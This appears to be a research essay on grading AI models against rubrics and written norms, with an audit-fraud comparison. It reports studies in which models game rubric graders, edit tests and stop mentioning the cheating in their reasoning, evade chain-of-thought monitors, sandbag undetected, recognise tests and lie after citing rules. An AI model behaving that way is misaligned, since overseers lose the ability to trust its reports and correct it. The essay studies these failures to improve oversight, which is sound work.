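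Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and asked what share of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 if the training grader credits a criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and all three panel members reject criteria worth 26 of that 40, the rate is 65%.

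| Field | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, end | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the newly credited criteria were, by the panel's standard, credited wrongly. With the strong grader, the rate of wrong credit was lower and showed no upward trend. In medicine, the rate under the weak grader again rose by about 25 percentage points for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

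The 65% error rate applies only to new credits, not to everything the grader credited. The weakly graded model also did improve for a while. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, it rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strongly graded model finished at 0.316. A developer who watched only the weak grader's reward would have seen it rise and had no reason to stop training.

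A test before training would have shown little sign of how far the two graders would diverge. On answers that human experts had marked, the weak grader scored only about four to six points lower than the strong one on a 100-point measure. The strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the 15–28% of credits that it did. The team ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs.

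### Half a requirement, full credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In the largest group, 32.9%, the criterion had at least two parts and the grader accepted one, as in the iron example. In another 21.1%, the response was merely on the right topic, and in 17.9%, the grader inferred a claim that the response never made. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

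Clearer instructions alone would probably not fix this. The team had already told the grader in its prompt to reject a criterion if any part was missing, unless the criterion only gave examples.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether the credit graders give depends on content. They took 1,000 responses that a grader had judged correct and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving the generic statements. As a control, they deleted generic statements and kept the required content.

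| Grader | Kept the credit without the required content | Kept the credit without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For these responses, GPT-4o-mini was only 93.1 / 82.0 ≈ 1.14 times as likely to give credit when the required content was present as when it was absent. The ratio for GPT-5.4-mini was 1.36. These likelihood ratios are close to 1, the value at which a pass is no evidence that the content is present. The graders would presumably do better on a random sample, because these responses had all already earned the credit and some deletions may have been incomplete.

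In one of the paper's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. This resembles the surgical checklists on which staff ticked boxes for checks nobody had made, except that here the grader ticks the box.

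### Why an accurate grader is not enough

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model before and after they trained it on medical questions using the strong grader. Their panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

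Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model had learned to include more, and its answers had nearly tripled in length. The rubrics rewarded this by giving about 90% of their weight to things that should appear in an answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. Facts that belong in an answer are much easier to list than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

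The instructions may have tilted this comparison. Judges without the rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The same kind of comparison was also much closer on HealthBench questions, where the original model won 57% of the 718 pairs that were not ties. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. Rubrics written by professionals may be harder to game, but the comparison can't establish this because training did not use those rubrics.

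A separate experiment supports the finding for medicine but not for every field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with rubrics, then had two other judges compare its answers with the original model's without a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the original model's answer in about 66% of pairs and the other in about 94%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model's answer.

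The paper attributes the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, as well as to the missing criteria. A response that misses the most important criterion can make up the points elsewhere, and training favours whichever criteria are easiest to meet. The team tested this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

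For example, the trained model's response to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care. An auditor who checked each item separately could easily miss this failure.

### Stronger graders and earlier stopping

The most obvious fix is a better grader. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a better grader removed most of the wrong credits. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by one panel member without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell in both fields because a better grader applies the rubric more accurately but leaves it incomplete. Strong graders also cost more, which matters when they must read every attempt in a training run.

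A cheaper option is to keep the weak grader and stop training before the damage outweighs the gains. To decide when to stop, the team proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. The model answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how far the model's probability for those answers falls when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for. Under the weak grader, it stopped narrowing around the time the panel's scores peaked. In all four runs, these two points were within 100 training steps of each other.

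This would help a developer notice that the model has stopped learning anything useful from a weak grader. It can't expose a fault in the rubric, because the baseline is what the model writes when it follows the rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric as written but ignore a random subset of its criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each training step. They grade all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning credit every time.

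They trained models against GPT-4o-mini and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check them on separate benchmarks. The table gives its average scores late in training for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |

In a smaller model, the largest medical gain was 3.0 points. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the stronger judge rejected also fell. In the science test, however, it was still 29.5% with half the criteria dropped, down from 37.3% without dropout.

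Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's scores fell 21.5 points from their peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above either run's late average. But finding the peak requires a second judge or some other signal, which dropout doesn't need.

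Dropout, or dropping criteria at random, can't do more, apparently because the reward still favours the same responses on average. If the developer drops each criterion with probability f, a response's expected advantage over the others in its group is multiplied by 1 − f, and the training algorithm cancels that factor. Dropout adds noise, mostly to responses whose lead depends on a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. If the grader credits empty text on every criterion, or the rubric omits an important one, dropout won't correct the problem.

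Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further, because a trick can still earn credit under one copy when the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the model's attempts, scored 27.0 in medicine, worse than using the unchanged rubric.

### Criteria that must hold together

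*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a repair called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a professional protocol. In an emergency these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care:

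group's credit = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

where each q is 1 if the response complies with that criterion and 0 if not. In the iron example, a group made of all three criteria would earn nothing without the warning, so naming foods could no longer compensate for leaving it out.

The team measured coverage (how much of HealthBench's detailed rubrics a response satisfied) and appropriateness (whether it met criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training). A language model judged both.

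| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, each group must hold in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length was not the main cause. But in medicine, a single score for the whole list did as well as ProRubric, which makes it doubtful that strict grouping is the important part. In science, ProRubric did better than the simpler alternatives.

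All the trained versions in the table still score well below the original model on appropriateness. The groups' scores are added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and ProRubric's answers were over three times as long as the original model's. Merging all the groups into one would prevent this, but then the attempts at a question often all got the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, although at the larger model size it lowered the score on a science benchmark by 12 points.

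ProRubric has the grader give one verdict on a description with several requirements, but the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was giving credit when only part of such a description was met. ProRubric therefore seems to need a grader strong enough to check every part.

### Revising the rubric

A developer can try to close loopholes in a rubric as training exposes them. Fan and Yoon alternate between training the model and revising the rubric based on its latest responses. For instance, a revision might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which would deny credit to the stent answer. They accept a revision only if it brings the grader's judgments closer to reference judgments on other cases and preserves the criterion's original meaning. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails.

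They also change the grading. The grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and uses the lowest. The whole method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over training with a fixed grader. The gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points on the harder part of HealthBench. These gains reflect several changes, so they don't measure the effect of revising the rubric alone.

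Taking the lowest score helps only if the grader notices the problem in at least one of the three checks, and the same model performs them all. Revisions must preserve what the original rubric required, so they can't add a requirement that its author forgot.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for requirements missing from a rubric before training starts. One model writes a response that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious defect, and another repairs the rubric to catch it. These two steps repeat for up to seven rounds. In a simple case, a response to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, and the repaired one also checks the continent.

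The repaired rubrics ranked the better of two responses higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. But they still ranked nearly a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and a few rounds of deliberate attacks can't expose every flaw that a model may find over thousands of training steps.

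Revising the rubric creates a problem for norm-based supervision that these accuracy figures don't measure. Once a developer's own models have rewritten a profession's criteria, a high score shows compliance with the developer's version. The profession would have to review the changes before anyone could call the revised criteria its standard.

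## Training that changes the wording of reasoning and not the reasoning

Training against a grader that noticed every sign of bad reasoning in a trace could still go wrong, because a model can raise its score either by reasoning better or by no longer writing down the parts that lose marks. Experiments at OpenAI, and some accidents there and at Anthropic, give a fair idea of when to expect each result, although none of them involved a profession's written norm.

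### A coding agent that stopped mentioning its cheating

The clearest evidence comes from programming, where researchers can check for some kinds of cheating without relying on the trace. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) first describes one of OpenAI's most advanced models while it was being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. The model had found two general ways to cheat. It could quit before all the tests had run, or trigger an error that made the system skip them. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the trace, because the model often wrote down what it was about to do.

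The team tried penalising a less advanced model whenever its trace revealed cheating. The model could edit the tests for its tasks, although the prompt prohibited this. The team counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests.

They trained two versions of the model. The first was rewarded for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, but its traces described the cheating so openly that, by halfway through, a monitor reading only the traces caught nearly every case. The second was rewarded only if it passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing.

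Light pressure early in training helped the penalised model produce more genuine solutions than the first version without cheating more often. Under heavier pressure later in the same run, it still cheated less than the first version, but at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical trace, the model considered a few sensible fixes, named the files it wanted to check, and then changed a test to make it pass.

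*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls this "implicit reward hacking", in which a plausible but made-up line of reasoning masks the exploit. The penalised model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, so someone who cared only about results might still prefer it. But the developer would have lost the means of finding the cheating that remained. Baker and colleagues could measure it only because they knew which files to restore, and a literature review has nothing equivalent to restore.

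This kind of cheating was also easy to hide from that monitor, which could not see the model's actions. Changing a test takes little planning, and anyone who looked at the edited files would have noticed the change.

### Why silence can pay better than reform

As a simplified example of the incentive, suppose honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time and cheating always passes. The monitor catches 95% of the cheating described in the model's trace and none of the rest, and it raises no false alarms.

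| What the model does | Average reward for passing the tests | Average reward if the monitor must also stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty makes open cheating score lower than honest work, but silent cheating still scores highest. This may also explain why light pressure helped. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. If the model rarely cheats silently at first, the penalty mostly moves it towards honest attempts. Once it cheats silently often enough, training strengthens that instead.

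Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of the reward and using it to filter finished solutions. They drew solutions from each model until one satisfied the monitor, up to a limit of 32. Midway through training, the model trained without the penalty often failed to produce an acceptable solution. That is inconvenient, but the developer can tell that something is wrong. The model trained with the penalty could always produce one, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a growing share of its accepted solutions were cheats. The share stayed low for the other model. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep paying a fixed wage when a bonus would draw effort away from what the owner can't measure.

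The team concludes that the usual safety case for process supervision is too simple, because grading the steps can make them less informative. It suggests keeping some outcome supervision and perhaps grading only part of the trace. For example, a developer training a model to review medical studies could grade the methods section of the final report against the written norm and leave the working notes ungraded.

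### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Not every reward on a trace should have this effect. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) propose predicting it from how the reward on the text relates to the reward on the output. The two can be aligned, orthogonal (unrelated) or in conflict. If the total reward is

R = R(output) + R(text)

then the question is whether the behaviour that raises the first term also raises the second when the model describes it truthfully. In the coding experiment it did not, because cheating raised the output reward and an honest account of the cheating lost it.

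The same three cases can arise in the review of iron supplements:

| Relation | What the norm asks for | What the output reward favours | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Record how each trial assigned its treatments | Correct answers to questions with known answers | The model takes more account of trial design, because that helps it answer correctly |
| Orthogonal | List the search terms before the results | Correct answers to questions with known answers | The model adopts the layout and judges the trials as before |
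| In conflict | Never relax the question to reach a wanted result | High ratings from users who hope that iron works | The model keeps relaxing the question and stops giving the real reason |

The results for medical models fit this scheme reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues rewarded evidence-based steps along with correct answers, and accuracy rose, as it should when rewards are aligned. We can't tell from this gain whether the traces also became more honest. When Bhatt and Zitnik trained a model on guideline paths, accuracy fell, which suggests that the path and the answer were partly in conflict. Crediting a path only when the answer was right reduced that conflict.

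Orthogonal items shouldn't teach a model to hide anything, but they are a common source of box-ticking. Sound and unsound reviews can list their search terms equally well, so once every review lists them, that item has a likelihood ratio of 1. A review can score high on a rubric with many such items while failing the few that matter.

Whether a norm conflicts with the output reward depends on what the reward favours, not only on how the norm is worded. Suppose the norm requires a model to report how many analyses it tried. If the reward favours findings that hold up in new data, the model gains little by hiding failed analyses and may benefit from reporting them. If the reward favours "compelling" findings, as the request to GPT-6-Luna did, each failed analysis the model reports weakens its case. Training on the same rule could therefore improve one developer's model and teach another's to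 conceal its failed analyses.

Ought's original proposal would avoid the conflict by never scoring the outcome. But rewarding text alone doesn't train a model to write true entries rather than ones that merely look true, unless the grader can tell them apart. The maths model that learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem was also trained without an outcome reward.

Sorting the norms before training may be hard, because it requires knowing what the model could gain by breaking each one. OpenAI's researchers discovered the two general ways of skipping tests only after their model had started using them.

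A conflict can arise even when no grader reads the trace. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from writing too differently from how it wrote before training. The model trained with the penalty cheated, but its traces did not match what it did, while the model trained without it cheated openly. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the trace close to what a well-behaved model would write, while the reward for passing the tests changed the model's actions. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer can cause the problem without meaning to supervise the reasoning.

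### Graders that saw traces by accident

Partly because of such results, OpenAI says it is committed to not directly optimising the reasoning traces of its most advanced models, and Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitoring of reasoning traces. In 2026 both companies disclosed that they had done some training of this kind by mistake.

In an April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work or a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know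 how far this had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it might have improved their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

It wasn't the first time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6, and an earlier episode with Claude Opus 4 in which the company had apparently not settled whether it wanted to avoid the practice. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that somebody inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would have found the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is

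1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, the chance would have been under 1%. Redwood suggests a more sensitive test, which is to alter only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

Anthropic revised its estimates in August. The blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes them:

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed traces |
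|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, but the list of affected models is longer. The company had several times believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, and then found more. A news report carried by Webull says that the 2.7% is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

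According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, although it has no evidence that the traces became less faithful. The sign of damage came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Success was still rare, and a more capable model might have improved even without the exposure.

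### What OpenAI's analysis could rule out

In some of OpenAI's training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, graders could read the models' reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found these cases by building a system that detects such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account of what happened.

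OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and had three main reasons:

- Seeing the trace made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores.
- The models' scores for monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change selected properties of the traces, such as how confident they sounded. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accidents had.

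Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The rest of the concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those. They would make up

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

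of all the attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by a slip.) The model might then learn not to mention the wish, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer thought suppression of this sort plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

A leading model's training is so large that even a tiny fraction of it can be a large amount. The comparison of graders could not rule out that the trace changed 1% of the scores, because two graders with slightly different prompts and no access to the trace might disagree more often than that. Redwood guesses that the whole run covered ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), since OpenAI keeps the real figure secret. If so, up to 1% × 1.5% of them, or 1.5 billion, could have put pressure on the trace. That might exceed the total in almost any published experiment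 on the subject.

An average score can also hide a decline on some questions. When OpenAI tracked two earlier training runs, monitorability barely changed overall, but it fell on some questions where a hint gave away the answer, and the reasoning traces there got shorter. A model also has the least need to write out its reasoning on those questions.

Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main pressure on traces at either company. Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, so a new model can pick up an old one's habit of leaving things out. Rewards on final answers can also change how a model writes its trace. Redwood guesses that this spillover is stronger in Anthropic's models, which don't sharply separate thinking from answering. The spillover is a problem for the plan to grade only the methods section of a literature review, because a model that learns to sound rigorous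 there may start writing its working notes in the same style.

### How much control models have over their traces

For most of this time, developers were somewhat reassured because models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words that the problem would naturally require. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

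Larger models had somewhat more control. But control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell by more than a factor of ten as one small model was trained on maths with reinforcement learning. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring them increased control only slightly.

This evidence bears on whether a model could decide to mislead a monitor, not on whether training could make its traces misleading. Baker's coding agent didn't need to follow an instruction about its trace, because the reward favoured attempts whose traces happened not to mention cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that direct pressure on traces could make them harder to monitor, even in models with little control over them.

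Anthropic tested deliberate rewording more directly. It took transcripts in which its monitoring reliably detected cheating and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt, the detection rate fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitoring would still have flagged every kind of cheating as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and learn from the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the cases below the threshold for a severe problem.

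Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train against this monitoring. Training with a norm-based grader in the reward is closer to that test. The model wouldn't normally see the grader's reasoning, but it would get far more than 50 attempts.

Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase and found that the model's performance didn't suffer. This is good evidence that the model wasn't using a private code. It also means that much of the wording could change without affecting the answer, so training that rewards certain wording can change the wording without changing the reasoning.

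The reassurance about control lasted only about six months, until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

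OpenAI stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

Training on traces may have had nothing to do with Astra's less legible traces. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model could do more of its reasoning without writing anything. Forkast links this design to the less legible traces, but several experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried mainly about the precedent and did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

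OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The improvement may well be real, but to the extent that the flags depended on what the model wrote in its traces, a model that wrote less revealing traces would have received fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

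### Teaching a model to cite written principles

In deliberative alignment, a developer writes down principles and trains a model to reason about them before it acts. OpenAI uses this idea in its products, and says in its system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* that reasoning helps models follow the guidelines and policies OpenAI sets. Of the methods large companies use, this is probably the closest to norm-based supervision, although the company writes the norms itself.

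OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a stress test of the method, carried out with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception. The team trained versions of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on a short set of principles. The first forbids strategic deception and covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Others require the model to report violations, to treat uncertain cases as violations, and to accept no rationalisation for breaking the rules. The team then measured covert actions in more than 180 environments that different researchers had built.

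| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chat conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows show roughly thirtyfold falls in situations unlike those used in training. The trained models also quoted and applied the principles in their traces, as a supervisor would hope.

The models sometimes realised that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from a trace, and rarer when they inserted them. The training had also made these thoughts more frequent, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

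Better recognition of tests probably doesn't explain the whole drop in covert actions. Suppose the training had changed only how often o3 recognised a test. Since recognition lowers the rate of covert actions, the rate in unrecognised tests must have been at least the original average of 13%. For the new average to fall to 0.4%, no more than 0.4 / 13, or about 3%, of the tests could have gone unrecognised. o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests and take almost no covert actions in those. That seems unlikely, although counting written suspicions could not settle the matter. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal state found Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so in its trace.

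In the chat conversations, which are a guide to ordinary use, the training cut deception by only a little over half. These conversations included cases where ChatGPT falsely claimed to have improved a user's code. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is awareness of being tested.

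The remaining failures show that citing a principle is weak evidence of good behavior. In some traces, a trained model made up a principle that required scheming and then acted on it. In others, it correctly concluded that it was not supposed to lie, and lied anyway. A grader that rewarded any mention of the principles might have rewarded both. It could catch the invented principle by comparing the trace with the written list, but to catch the lie, it would have to check what the model did next.

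## Checks that test the substance, and how AI differs from the human cases

A model can cite a rule against lying and then lie, so a grader needs evidence from a source other than the model to catch it. Supervisors of auditors have the same problem, because an audit file can record work that nobody did.

### An audit firm that copied its files

The SEC (2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Auditors must keep workpapers, which record what they tested and what they found. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied the workpapers from a client's earlier audit, changed the dates and passed them off as the record of the new one. The copied papers regularly described planning meetings that never took place, and they falsely recorded that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the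 work.

The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings that relied on the firm's work contained audits or reviews that did not meet professional standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Neither may practise before the SEC again.

Each of these files recorded a planning meeting, a list of tests and the necessary approvals, and a reader would have had to compare it with the previous year's file to see that only the dates had changed.

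The approvals could also have exposed the firm. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one staff member usernames for the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer, and that person signed for all three within seconds. Because the firm controlled the usernames, they didn't prove who had signed. The sign-off times were better evidence, assuming the audit software recorded them automatically.

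The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, had already reported serious problems in *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). In all ten audits that the PCAOB inspected, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. In one, the firm tested revenue only by comparing it with the previous year's figure and checking part of it against the client's own information system. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which would leave under 14 hours for each if he worked 2,000 hours. The second reviewers all signed as "DA" through an account that other staff could also use.

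So reading the files revealed missing work, but a file can't show whether a meeting it describes took place. The inspectors had only the auditor's papers and the client's public disclosures, with no direct access to the client's managers or books. Inspections also cover few audits. Fortune (2024) reports that small firms are typically inspected every three years, and that BF Borgers was inspected more often but that no inspection had yet covered its audits of Trump Media, its best-known client.

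### Five ways to look beyond the file

The same kinds of evidence are available for an AI system's work:

| Check | What the checker sees | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | The work as it happens | Entries for work nobody did, and steps done without attention | People and models may behave better when they notice the observer |
| Records the supervised party doesn't write | Files opened, searches run, times | False claims about actions | Opening a paper doesn't show that anyone used it |
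| Repeating the work | A second result to compare with the first | Invented entries and selective reporting | The second attempt can repeat the first one's mistake |
| Outcomes | Whether the conclusion was right | Norms that people meet and still get bad answers | Results come late, and poor work is often right by luck |
| A grader kept out of training | The same trace or answer | Text that earns credit only from the training grader | It may have the same blind spots as the training grader |

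Direct observation exposed the false ticks on surgical checklists, but it takes time. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, warns that observation covers only the moment when it happens and may change how people work. Software can record every session of an AI agent, which largely solves the problem of coverage. Observation can still change behaviour, because models sometimes recognise tests and behave better in them.

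Checking records that the supervised party doesn't write is usually the easiest of these checks. Under the PCAOB's standard, evidence from an independent, knowledgeable source ranks above evidence from inside the company, and asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. Asking a model whether it read a paper yields the same kind of evidence as asking the staff. A tool log is better evidence, provided the model can't edit it.

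But a log shows only that the model opened the paper. Shin addresses this by planting errors in the files an agent has to read. An agent that opens all fifty files and reports none of the errors probably made little use of the files, although it may have honestly missed a few errors. Judgements are harder to check. Weighing a trial's risk of bias leaves no distinctive log entry, so a developer can confirm that the model opened the methods section but not that it assessed the methods.

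Repeating the work is expensive. After the BF Borgers case, the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) told the firm's clients that another auditor would have to audit every financial year shown in their new annual reports. Repeating a random sample costs less. Suppose a model rates 40 iron trials for risk of bias and invents 10 of the ratings. If a checker picks five trials at random, the chance of picking at least one invented rating is

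1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 78%

The checker would still miss an invented rating that happened to be right. The sample also has to be random. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors can't project results from items they picked for a particular feature, such as size, onto the rest.

Checking outcomes is the only one of the five checks that tests whether the norm itself works. If reviews that follow every step keep recommending treatments that later fail, something is wrong with the steps or with how the model carries them out. But a few good outcomes are only weak evidence that a method is sound. Suppose a sound method reaches the right conclusion 95% of the time and an unsound one 85%. The sound method would get ten out of ten right about 60% of the time and the unsound one about 20%, so ten correct answers in a row would only triple the odds that the method is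 sound.

BF Borgers is an extreme example. The PCAOB listed none of the ten deficient audits as having an incorrect opinion, a category for cases where the inspection leads to a correction of the accounts. The board often can't tell from what it sees whether accounts are right, so these may still have been wrong. But many companies report their figures correctly whether or not anyone audits them, so an auditor who does nothing will usually endorse accurate accounts.

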